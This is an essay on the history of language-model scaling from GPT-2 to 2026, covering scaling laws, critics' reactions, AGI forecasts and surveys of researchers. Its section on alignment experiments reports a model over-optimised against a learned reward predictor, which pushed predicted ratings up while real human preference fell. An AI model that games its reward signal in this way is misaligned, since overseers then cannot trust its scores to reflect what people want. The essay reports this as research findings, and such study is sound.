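| Predict the last word of a passage | 63.2% | Previous best 59.2%, people over 95% |
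| Answer questions about a passage (score out of 100) | 55 | People 89, and the best trained system nearly as high |
| Translate French into English (BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations) | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system that learned without translated examples |
| Answer factual questions from memory | 4.1% | 30 to 50% for systems that could look up the answer |

GPT-2's summaries scored hardly better than sentences picked at random. Radford and colleagues got it to summarise news articles by adding "TL;DR" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") at the end. The summaries scored 21.4 on a standard measure, compared with 21.0 for three random sentences from the article. Without the "TL;DR", GPT-2's score fell by 6.4 points, so the hint did help. Its translations from English into French were slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary. But the researchers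 were surprised that it could translate at all, since they had tried to remove non-English pages from its training data and had left only about 10 megabytes of French.

OpenAI's researchers also checked whether GPT-2 had simply memorised the tests. On average, about 3% of the eight-word sequences in the language modelling tests also appeared in the training text. Only one of the 273 pronoun questions appeared there in a context that gave away the answer. Memorisation raised the scores a little, but not enough to explain them.

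OpenAI trained four versions of GPT-2 in different sizes, and scores mostly rose steadily with size. The largest correctly answered 5.3 times as many factual questions as the smallest. In its public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it expected scores on tasks such as translation to keep improving with more compute and data, because these tasks are part of predicting text in general. This forecast turned out to be right when OpenAI introduced GPT-3 fifteen months later.

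OpenAI was fairly candid about GPT-2's weaknesses in its announcement. About half of the model's samples were reasonable on topics common in its training data, but it could do poorly on technical ones. Its text sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason, or described fires burning under water.

### How much better would a bigger network be?

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) gave formulas for the improvement. It was published before OpenAI announced GPT-3 and covered networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. It reported each network's loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A network that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of about 2.30.

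If the amount of data and the length of training don't hold the network back, the loss depends on its number of weights, $N$:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

This gives 2.30 for a network of GPT-2's size and 1.60 for one of GPT-3's size. The ratio between them depends only on the exponent:

$$\left(\frac{175}{1.5}\right)^{-0.076} \approx 0.70$$

So the formula predicts a loss about 30% lower, which is like raising the probability of the right token from 10% to 20%. As with the curves Hestness and colleagues had measured at Baidu, the loss fell regularly but required large increases in scale. Halving it by enlarging the network would take about 9,000 times as many weights. The exponent for compute was only 0.050, so halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute, even if developers used it as efficiently as possible.

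The results also supported Amodei's view that clever design doesn't matter much, at least among transformers. A network with six very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a network with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. Older LSTM networks did about as well as transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. This is some evidence for Amodei's later remark about the slope of LSTMs.

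Kaplan and colleagues' advice about how to use more compute turned out to be wrong. They recommended putting most of any increase into a bigger network, reasoning that bigger networks learn more from each token. With ten times as much compute, the network would be 5.5 times as big but train on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict their own exponents, under which doubling the data reduces the loss by about 6% and doubling the network's size reduces it by only 5%.

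But their formulas couldn't all hold indefinitely. They recommended increasing the data in proportion to $C^{0.27}$, where $C$ is compute. If data is the limit, the loss falls only in proportion to $D^{-0.095}$, where $D$ is the number of tokens:

$$\left(C^{0.27}\right)^{-0.095} \approx C^{-0.026}$$

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" predicted that the loss would fall in proportion to $C^{-0.050}$, where $C is the compute used for training. That is nearly twice as fast as the recommended growth in training text would allow, so at some point there would be too little text to reach the predicted loss.

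Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the analysis in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) with more than 400 networks, many of them larger. They concluded that the network and the data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They traced part of the difference from Kaplan and colleagues' result to the learning rate, which sets how much training adjusts the weights at each step. Developers normally reduce it as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every network, so when they looked at the loss partway through a run, the learning rate was still too high. This made short training runs look worse than they were.

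To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a network called Chinchilla with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many weights but much less data, and it did better on a wide range of tests. Chinchilla had about 20 tokens for each weight, and GPT-3 had 1.7. If 20 is about right, the best network OpenAI could have trained with GPT-3's compute would have had

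$$\sqrt{\frac{175 \text{ billion} \times 300 \text{ billion}}{20}} \approx 51 \text{ billion weights}$$

and about a trillion tokens of text. GPT-3 was therefore more than three times too big for its training. This made the case for scaling stronger in one way, because better results were available for the same money. It also made scaling depend more on the supply of good text, which companies can't increase just by buying more chips.

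### What GPT-3 could do with a few examples

OpenAI trained GPT-3 much as it had trained GPT-2, but with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. Training used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, only twice OpenAI's estimate for 2017's AlphaGo Zero. If the trend OpenAI reported in 2018 had continued, the largest training run of May 2020 would have used roughly 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 therefore stood out less for the amount of compute than for using it on something more useful than board games.

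Tom Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Few-shot learning means doing a new task from a few examples in the input, with no further training. To test addition, they gave GPT-3 several sums with their answers and then one without an answer. The network's weights stayed the same, so it did not retain anything it learned from the examples.

| Arithmetic | Correct with no examples | Correct with examples |
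|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 80.4% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 29.2% |

Nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to do arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched its training text for the three-digit addition problems in their test and found fewer than 1% of them. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as not carrying a one, which suggests that it was calculating answers rather than reproducing memorized ones.

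The next-largest version, with 13 billion weights, got only about half the two-digit sums right and fewer than 10% of the harder ones. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the difference in size should reduce the loss by only about 18%. Part of the jump in accuracy comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. A network that gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 80% of the time will get only 51% of the answers right, and at 95% per digit it will get 86%. Even so, nobody could have predicted GPT-3's arithmetic score from the loss curve.

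The improvement over GPT-2 was also large on language tasks:

| Task | GPT-2 | GPT-3 with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a passage | 63.2% | 86.4% |
| Answer questions about a passage | 55 | 85 |
| Translate French into English | 11.5 | 39.2 |
| Answer factual questions from memory | 4.1% | 29.9% |

GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in more than size. About 7% of GPT-3's training text was in languages other than English, which must have helped with translation, and GPT-2 was given no examples of how to answer in the last-word test. GPT-3 correctly answered 65.2% of 374 analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam, compared with an average of 57% for college applicants.

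GPT-3 did much worse on some tasks that people find easy. When Brown and colleagues tested whether it could tell if a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it was right 49.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a difficult test of whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, it scored between 34% and 40%, where guessing would give 33%. It could hardly ever correct a word spelled backwards, probably partly because the network receives text as tokens rather than individual letters.

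### Does a lower loss lead to general intelligence?

GPT-3 was good evidence that the loss would keep falling smoothly as networks grew to a hundred times the size of GPT-2. It also showed that training on text could produce abilities nobody had aimed for. This answered some of the critics' complaints. Lake and colleagues had allowed that a network might learn new tasks quickly if it had first learned from a huge amount of other material, and GPT-3 did this to some extent.

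In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues weren't sure whether the model was learning new tasks from the examples in its prompt or only recognising tasks it had already learned during training. It had almost certainly learned translation during training, since a few sentences aren't enough to learn French. They also warned that scaling up models trained to predict text might eventually run into the limits of that objective, or might already be doing so.

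In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern gave the best-known argument that a lower loss would lead to general intelligence. He measured loss in bits per character, which starts at 8 for an untrained network. It falls to about 5 as the network learns which letters are common, and to 3 or 4 as it learns words. At around 2, the network's sentences start to make sense. From there, each small improvement requires the network to learn something harder, such as how to keep track of who is alive in a story, or that ice cream in a freezer won't melt.

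Gwern used the example of a pronoun to show how little an obvious mistake can affect a network's loss. If a network can't tell whether to refer to Janelle as "he" or "she" and gives each a probability of one half, this adds one bit to its loss. In a sentence of 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character, though any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Gwern concluded that the last fraction of a bit between networks and people contains most of what we call intelligence. If a network could predict every text, including conversations and maths lessons, as well as a person could, he didn't see how anyone could say that it lacked understanding.

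This is a good reason to think that perfect prediction would require intelligence. Gwern said the argument had never convinced him before GPT-3, because it didn't show that a real network would learn to predict that well. A network might need more text than exists, or keep memorising facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 weakened his doubts but couldn't remove them, because if reasoning makes as small a difference to the loss as it does in the pronoun example, a network can get very close to the best possible score without learning to reason well.

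He also used a doubtful measure of human ability. He put people at about 0.7 bits per character, but the mathematician Claude Shannon's classic estimate ranges from 0.6 to 1.3. GPT-2 had already reached 0.98 on one collection of text, which is within that range. In *Language Models are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at the task than even quite small language models, though those models were obviously less intelligent than people in most other ways. So matching people's prediction score isn't a sign of AGI unless the people have as long as they like to think about each word.

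Gwern also overstated GPT-3's improvement. He wrote that it had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 appears to be in nats, the unit Kaplan and colleagues used. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the fall was about 25%. Even this figure is rough, because the two networks were tested on different texts. The fall is slightly smaller than Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicts, as one would expect if GPT-3 had too little data. The correction arguably helps Gwern's case, because it means a smaller change in the loss produced all the new abilities.

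He acknowledged that the formulas did not predict these abilities. In his own list of questions, he asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that they would appear at this size, and answered, "Not that I know of."

### Reactions to GPT-2

GPT-2 impressed people who followed AI closely, but they disagreed about what its text showed. Five days after the announcement, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence* that the model's unplanned abilities were the important part. A machine learning researcher had told him that GPT-2 was just a pattern matcher that blended up the internet, but Alexander thought people weren't so different. He argued that GPT-2 was a step in the right direction, though possibly a small one.

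Later that month, the mathematician and writer Sarah Constantin published *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. She found that GPT-2's samples looked normal when she skimmed them but stopped making sense when she read carefully. OpenAI's most famous sample, for example, is a news story about the discovery of four-horned unicorns. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass for a person only with readers who weren't paying attention, and that people write and read without much thought more often than they realise. Her essay was a useful warning for anyone judging AI by samples, but it didn't settle whether bigger networks could write text that made sense to careful readers, which later models mostly did.

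Jessica Taylor, who had led MIRI's machine-learning agenda, was more sceptical. In July 2019 she argued in *The AI Timelines Scam* that people had financial and social reasons to say AGI was near. Such claims attract money and attention, and nobody can check them if the evidence is secret. She compared the situation with the 1980s, when a Japanese government project to build intelligent computers helped start a rush of spending in other countries and then fell far short of its promises.

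Taylor had a point about the incentives. OpenAI had set up a company that March to raise money from investors, and it had an obvious interest in persuading them that scaling would work. But people with such an incentive might make that claim whether or not it is true. Her argument is a reason to discount what OpenAI's staff said about the future, but not the scores in the GPT-2 paper, which others could check once OpenAI released the full network that November.

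### Reactions to GPT-3

The first response to GPT-3 was muted. The day after the paper came out, the blogger nostalgebraist published *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. He thought that GPT-2 had been the real advance, because it showed how much a transformer could gain from size, and that GPT-3 only repeated this at greater expense. He wasn't impressed by the few-shot results either. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. A version of Google's BERT with about one five-hundredth as many weights scored 69.0 after additional training on each task, and the best system scored 89.

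The comparison with BERT was accurate, but BERT needed separate training for every task, while GPT-3 needed only a few examples. Nostalgebraist judged GPT-3 by how well it did on each test, but GPT-3's supporters cared more about how many different things one network could do. Gwern agreed that the standard tests revealed little about what GPT-3 could write. People began to notice that summer, when OpenAI gave some of them access. In July a programmer showed GPT-3 writing the code for a web page from a description in plain English.

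Gwern had been surprised as well. Results from other large networks had led him to think that the returns to size were already starting to shrink and that it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion weights. After GPT-3, he thought networks with trillions of weights were possible and useful. He wrote that people like Sutskever and Amodei had been right about scaling and he had been wrong. Amodei remembers being only about 50% confident in 2019, and Yudkowsky later called GPT-3 some evidence for Amodei's view.

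In July 2020 the machine learning researcher Andy Jones published a post on the forum LessWrong titled *Are we in an AI overhang?* By an overhang he meant a period in which people could already build a much more powerful system but hadn't realised it was possible. He thought GPT-3 would lead companies such as Google and Facebook to start projects 100 times as big within months. Such companies could afford this. If GPT-3 cost about 5 million dollars to train, a project 100 times as expensive would have cost 500 million, or about 2% of what Google's parent company spent on research and development in 2019.

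Jones correctly predicted that companies would scale up, but expected it to happen sooner than it did. Gwern noted that October that nobody had trained an ordinary language model anywhere near GPT-3's size. He thought that Google and DeepMind had the computers but didn't believe in scaling enough to compete. Gwern acknowledged in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that by 2022 several organisations had trained their own equivalents and both Google and DeepMind were prioritising scaling. OpenAI hasn't published a compute figure for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, but outside estimates suggest it probably used about 70 times as much as GPT-3.

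Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought GPT-3 had the same problems as its predecessors. In August 2020 they published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review. They gave GPT-3 the beginnings of short stories that required common sense to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold has accidentally poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus and Davis concluded that it had learned how words go together without learning about the world.

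A test like this shows that GPT-3 was unreliable, but it is weaker evidence about what the network had learned. Grape juice is harmless, but in stories, sniffing a drink often comes before a poisoning, and GPT-3 was continuing a text without any instruction to be sensible. Gwern's rule was that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", since a different input might have produced the right answer. The rule is correct, but it makes it very hard to disprove a claim that a network understands something. For most practical purposes, a system that often fails to give an answer it has learned isn't much better than one that never learned it.

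Marcus and Davis were right that GPT-3 was unreliable, but less accurate about what would follow. Current chatbots easily answer questions like the one about the juice, though they aren't simply larger versions of GPT-3.

Gwern wrote in 2022 that the consensus on GPT-3 went from disappointment to claims that the result had been obvious all along. He was recalling this two years later and wanted to show that the critics had been wrong, so he may have exaggerated. The reactions from 2020 do at least include both enthusiasm and disappointment, though few people gave numbers.

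### Irpan's forecasts

Alex Irpan, who worked on machine learning for robots at Google, did give numbers. Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work, meaning at least 95% of it. He compared his forecasts from 2015 with new ones, and he revised them again in 2024:

| Chance that AGI has arrived | 2015 forecast | August 2020 forecast | 2024 forecast |
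|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2045 | by 2035 | by 2028 |
| 50% | by 2050 | by 2045 | by 2045 |
| 90% | by 2070 | by 2070 | by 2070 |

Between 2015 and 2020, he raised his estimate of the chance that AGI would arrive by 2045 from 10% to 50%. The date by which he gave AGI even odds of arriving moved by only five years, which makes the change look smaller than it was.

GPT-3 was only partly responsible for this. Irpan wrote that he had already changed his forecasts before people started experimenting with it, and that it was his reason for writing about them. He also now thought it was absurd that his 2015 forecast had put 40% of the probability into just five years. Machine learning had surprised him often enough that he wanted a wider range.

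In 2015 the most successful networks learned from examples that people had labelled, and he expected the labelling to hold back progress. A company can train a network ten times as big without hiring ten times as many people, but it would need that many to label ten times as many examples. Hestness and colleagues' results for images implied that a network ten times as big would need about 56 times as much data. GPT-3 avoided this problem by learning from text that nobody had labelled.

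He also raised his guess of how much compute would contribute to progress towards AGI, from half in 2015 to 65% by 2020, with better algorithms contributing the rest. He admitted that this split was crude, since new ideas help people use more compute and more compute lets them test more ideas. He still thought algorithms mattered, and he knew that Kaplan and colleagues' formulas would start to contradict each other at about a trillion weights, less than six times GPT-3's size. But he saw no good argument for being confident that a network 100 times as big as GPT-3 wouldn't be qualitatively different.

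Some of Irpan's reservations held up less well. In 2020 he wrote that GPT-3 had no notion of intent, and guessed that changing its training to add one would be much harder than it sounded. In 2024 he conceded that it had been fairly easy, because training a network to predict good responses to instructions made it act as if it followed them, which was close enough for most purposes. He had also thought it unlikely that a useful product would earn the money to pay for ever larger networks, since so many things had to go right. By 2024 he wrote that everything he had thought unlikely had come true.

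Yet Irpan left his 50% date at 2045. He explained that AGI might not take long if scaling kept working, but would take a good while if it stopped. More evidence for scaling therefore raised the chance of an early arrival without changing the later dates much. By then he put compute's share at about 80%. Irpan is only one person, and he said his dates came from a gut feeling, but he is an example of someone who was very impressed by GPT-3 and still thought AGI was probably decades away.

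### Alignment experiments with language models

Christiano's case for studying neural networks in 2016 depended on the chance that AGI would come from them. GPT-2 and GPT-3 led many people to think this was more likely. They also gave alignment researchers a new kind of system that could read and answer requests in ordinary language. OpenAI made early use of such a system in work published in September 2019, which trained GPT-2 from human preferences. Researchers could now read a system's output and see whether it was honest or helpful, and they no longer had to represent what people wanted as a score in a video game.

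In *The Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, described research that GPT-3 made possible. GPT-3 had probably learned a good deal about medicine from its training text, but if someone described their symptoms, it would try to continue the text, perhaps as a poorly informed stranger on a forum would. Researchers could try to get it to give the best advice it could. Cotra suggested having people without medical training supervise it, and then asking doctors to check the results. This would be a small-scale version of supervising an AGI that knows more than its supervisors, except that somebody could still find out whether the method had worked.

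Such experiments could produce results that nobody would have predicted from the loss curve. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked language models 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of superstitions or common misconceptions. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, because they were better at predicting what people write, including their mistakes. Alignment researchers had long argued that a system could get better at its training objective while getting worse at what people wanted, and *TruthfulQA* provided an example in a system that companies were already starting to use.

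Other experiments measured how far researchers could trust a method. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI continued the earlier work on summaries with more careful labelling. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion weights to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as big that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. But when the researchers trained a model too hard to satisfy the network that predicted people's ratings, the predicted ratings kept rising while people liked the summaries less and less. Because the outputs were short texts, the team could ask people to judge them and see where the predicted ratings began to diverge from people's actual preferences.

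Even someone who doubted that deep learning would lead to AGI had reason to do this kind of work, since companies were about to sell language models to the public and would need them to follow instructions and give truthful answers. Researchers could still only forecast whether the findings would apply to far more capable systems. There were also ordinary reasons to continue with theory. A mathematician who expected to be only 60% as productive after switching to experiments would need to think the experiments at least 1.7 times as valuable as her existing work to justify the switch.

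## What would count as deep learning having been enough?

The forecasts of 2016–2019 are hard to score because hardly anyone said where deep learning ended and a new paradigm began. The most capable AI systems of late 2026 are still mainly neural networks trained by gradient descent, but they also rely on several additions that weren't part of ordinary deep learning in 2016. If one of their successors is an AGI, people who expected deep learning to be enough will claim they were right, and so will some who thought it needed new ideas.

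### Four additions

The transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, can relate each word in a passage to any earlier one. Training on human feedback turns people's choices between answers into a score. Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model for reaching correct answers after working through a problem in writing. Tools and external memory let a model run programs, search the web and save notes to read later.

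| Addition | Does it fit Christiano's "prosaic AGI"? | Is it among Amodei's seven factors? | Had the critics asked for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | No | No |
| Training on human feedback | Yes, and he helped to develop it | Yes, as an objective | No |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Yes | Yes, as an objective | Partly, since Bengio wanted deliberate "System 2" thinking |
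| Tools and external memory | Probably | No | Partly, since Marcus wanted to combine networks with symbolic programs |

Christiano's test is the easiest to pass, because it rules out only qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works, and none of the four additions came from a new theory of intelligence. His broad definition made sense for choosing research that would stay useful as network designs changed. But it is a poor test of whether the deep learning of 2016 was enough, because almost the only AGIs that would clearly fail it are ones that people designed from a theory of reasoning, as MIRI hoped to, or copied from a brain.

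Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that he had "the same hypothesis" as in 2017. He counts human feedback and reinforcement learning under the fifth factor on his list, objectives that can keep scaling. Patel pointed out that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning like the ones for predicting text. Amodei replied that other companies had shown scores on maths contests rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic saw the same on many other tasks. For example, if ten times as much training raises a score from 40% to 55%, the next tenfold increase should raise it to 70%. Outsiders can't check how widely this holds without Anthropic's figures.

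The transformer fits his hypothesis less well. He says new methods don't matter very much, but Kaplan and colleagues found that older networks did worse than transformers on the later parts of a passage. Tools aren't on his list either. He could reasonably answer that running a program isn't a new way of learning, and that a capable enough model will use tools much as people do, but the model would still be relying on something outside itself.

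Marcus's demand, by contrast, may be too easy to satisfy. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, he described the old debate over whether AI should rest on symbol manipulation. Many researchers now want "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine symbol manipulation with neural networks. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* gives as an example a language model that turns a question into Python code, runs the code and puts the result back into words. By that standard, any chatbot that writes and runs a program is neurosymbolic. Marcus called neurosymbolic AI "a very large universe".

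Now suppose that AGI eventually arrives as a language model with all four additions. Whether deep learning was enough depends on what the forecaster meant:

| What the forecaster expected to be enough | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The network designs of 2016 with more compute and data | Wrong |
| Ever larger transformers that only learn to predict text | Wrong |
| Neural networks without any symbolic programs | Wrong if the system can't do the work without its tools |
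| Amodei's seven factors | Mostly right |
| Networks trained by gradient descent, whatever their design | Right, if tools are only an aid |
| Prosaic AGI | Right |

The methods added to larger networks made too much difference to ignore. Larger language models made little progress on the original ARC puzzles until OpenAI trained o3 to reason in steps. A 2019 prediction that bigger networks wouldn't solve such puzzles held for five years, and it still holds only if o3 doesn't count as a bigger network.

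### The boundary keeps moving

The meaning of "current methods" has also changed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes today's paradigm as training a large base model, training it further, letting it compute for longer when it answers, and surrounding it with helpful software. It reserves "paradigm shift" for a sharp departure from all this. Saying that the current paradigm will be enough is therefore a much safer claim in 2026 than it was in 2016, because the paradigm now includes most of what developers have found useful since then.

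*Position* (2026) draws the boundary elsewhere, between scaling a single model and building "agentic" systems. It argues that agents should get more attention because scaling is bringing smaller and smaller improvements. If a language model that uses tools and works in a team with copies of itself becomes an AGI, the current paradigm would have succeeded under the first definition, but scaling a single model would have fallen short under the second.

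*New Paradigms Won't Save You* offers a better question, which is how recently AGI and today's language models will have shared an ancestor. It dates modern deep learning to 2010, the transformer to 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback to 2022 and step-by-step reasoning to 2024. An AGI that branched off after 2024 would be a close relative of current chatbots. One that branched off between 2010 and 2017 would be a distant relative, but it would still be deep learning.

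Someone can therefore be wrong about language models and right about deep learning. The post puts Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer, in this position because he thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning but won't be language models. Marcus is harder to place because he expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, and a family tree can't easily show two branches joining.

### What Amodei and Brockman expect

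Amodei is now much more confident than the 50% he remembers from 2019. He told Patel he was about 90% sure that AI would become what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Of the remaining 10%, he put about half on events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories. He put the other 5% or so on AI being unable to fully learn tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR.

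That allows for very little doubt about the part of the argument with the least public evidence. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the answer, and Amodei's confidence depends on skills learned on those tasks carrying over to others. He said this was already happening, but that if his forecast failed, the likely reason would be that the skills hadn't carried over enough.

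Brockman's view has changed even more since June 2018, when he told reporters that OpenAI was "in a bit of a fog" about whether its methods would be enough. Around the start of April 2026 he said that OpenAI had settled the debate about how far text models could go, and that "it is going to go to AGI" (Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). He also said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" (Buntz, 2026, in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*). These remarks show that OpenAI is betting on text models to reach AGI, but nobody has a scale for measuring that percentage, and a debate about a system that doesn't exist yet can't be settled.

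Brockman uses "text model" to mean something much broader than GPT-3. He includes models that speak and make images, as long as they use the GPT design, and he describes a training process in which reinforcement learning follows text prediction. He also told Kantrowitz that progress now depended on more than the model, including the software that gives it information, connects it to the world and controls what actions it can take. GPT-3 had almost none of these additions.

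Brockman leaves out Sora, OpenAI's video generator, because it belongs to what he calls a different branch of the technology. OpenAI stopped offering video generation but continued the Sora research for robotics. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text, Brockman said "absolutely, yes". Sora is also a neural network, so if AGI turned out to need a model of the physical world like Sora, his bet on text would fail without deep learning having failed.

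Not everyone associated with scaling agrees with them. *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a blog post that collects remarks by leading researchers, quotes Hassabis as saying that AGI might need one or two big innovations. It also quotes Sutskever, who was confident in 2017 that enough hardware would lead people to the right algorithm but now doubts that making everything a hundred times bigger would transform what the models can do. The post notes that reasoning models and tools arrived after GPT-4, so it would have been premature to say when GPT-4 came out that nothing more was needed.

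### LeCun, Sutton and Marcus

In early 2025 LeCun told the news agency AFP that making large language models bigger wouldn't be enough to produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he was still saying they weren't a viable path to human-level intelligence.

Sutton objects to how the models learn. In a paraphrase that Patel wasn't sure Sutton would accept, a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and compute, or a specially built practice environment for every office program. Companies do build these environments, which suggests that the models can't learn a new job by doing it and, on this view, that developers are scaling the wrong thing.

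Buntz writes that Sutton reversed his position on language models, and quotes a message in which Sutton praised Marcus for persistently arguing that they were limited. But Sutton told Nature that the argument of "The Bitter Lesson" still applied and that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element was probably a mistake. LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with how neural networks learn. Both agree with Marcus that language models won't be enough, but reject the neurosymbolic remedy he has proposed for years.

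If AGI comes from a large network that learns continually from its own actions, LeCun and Sutton will have been right about language models, but Marcus's symbolic programs won't have been needed. Such a network would also fit Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI, and perhaps Amodei's hypothesis, since a reinforcement learning goal is one of the objectives he said could keep scaling.

In a keynote in October 2025, Marcus argued that scaling laws are observations like Moore's law, which eventually stopped holding, and that the recent models Llama 4, from Meta, and GPT-5, from OpenAI, had disappointed people. He also thinks it's a mistake to expect one mechanism to do everything, because the mind has different parts that work in different ways. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of molecules. But AlphaFold 3 consists largely of neural networks, so it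 is a better argument for specialised systems than against deep learning.

Later results have weakened Marcus's point about GPT-5. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5 at about three and a half hours. By May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what its tasks could measure. Progress on long tasks hadn't stalled, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from the additions, and Marcus's argument was mainly about scale.

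### How much text should a learner need?

Amodei began his answer to Sutton's objection by agreeing that there was "a genuine puzzle", because models train on trillions of words or parts of words and no person ever sees that many. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would need about 90,000 years to get through a trillion.

He suggested that training a model is partly like human learning and partly like evolution. A language model starts with random weights, whereas a baby's brain already has a lot of structure. A fair comparison for training would then include both the evolution of the brain and one person's education. He also said that a trained model learns quickly from whatever is in its input, which can hold about a million tokens.

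Neither part of this fully answers the objection. The human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, while GPT-2 trained on 40 gigabytes of text. Evolution can't have given people anything like a library of facts, and much of what they inherit must therefore be a good way of learning. But Sutton thinks the models lack this. A million tokens is also only about a month of language for the person in the example. That may be enough for a model to become familiar with a project, but people get better at their jobs over years, and a model's weights don't change when it reads its input.

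Patel asked why companies build so many practice environments if models already learn well from their input. Amodei compared the environments with the web pages that GPT-2 learned from. Developers hoped that variety would produce general ability, and nobody chose those pages to teach particular facts. He remembered giving an early model a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen, and watching it continue the pattern roughly as a statistician would. This is a sensible reason to build many environments, but it doesn't explain why a model needs so many more than a person does.

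Amodei's main defence is that the puzzle probably doesn't matter. That is reasonable if AGI means a system that can do most intellectual work, since employers may not care how much a model had to read first. But the puzzle matters a great deal if much of that work depends on spending months learning things that nobody has written down. Amodei concedes that existing models don't learn as people do, and his forecast depends on their not having to.

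### What 76% of researchers doubted

In the most quoted survey on this question, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Of the 475 respondents, about 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a company, and about 20% were students.

Fewer people may have answered this question, because respondents could choose their topics. Slightly over 55% chose the questions about reasoning and 31% chose those about AI with a physical body. If only 31% answered the question about AGI, that would be about 147 people, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and a clear majority would still be doubtful. A bigger worry is that people who choose to take part, and then choose a topic, may think differently from other researchers.

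News outlets reworded the AAAI survey question in ways that changed the claim. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that respondents doubted that scaling up large language models would be enough for human-level intelligence. TechSpot wrote that they doubted that adding more computing power and data to current models would be enough. Scientific American wrote that AAAI had asked whether neural networks alone would be enough. Someone could easily reject the first two ideas and still believe that neural networks alone would be enough.

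The wording allows two readings: respondents could have meant scaling alone or deep learning with additions. AIhub (2025) reported that AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when OpenAI was introducing its first reasoning models. A respondent might not yet have counted those models as a current approach, and might have expected something like them to provide what current approaches lacked.

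Another of AAAI's results suggests that many respondents wanted more than that. Of those who answered the questions about reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. That is about 160 people, or a third of everyone who took part. It is unclear how they calculated a percentage, since a model that writes a program and runs it could count as almost entirely neural or largely symbolic. Still, they evidently weren't thinking only of larger networks. Francesca Rossi, who led the project, said in IBM's *Beyond big models* that models would have to "truly understand, not just predict" to get anywhere near AGI.

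The result is good evidence that many academic researchers in early 2025 didn't expect continuing with current approaches to be enough. It is weak evidence that they expected deep learning to fail, and no evidence that they thought AGI was impossible. Tech Brew (2025) described a different survey, in which 51% of AI researchers said that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. That question didn't specify a method or a date.

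### No AGI yet

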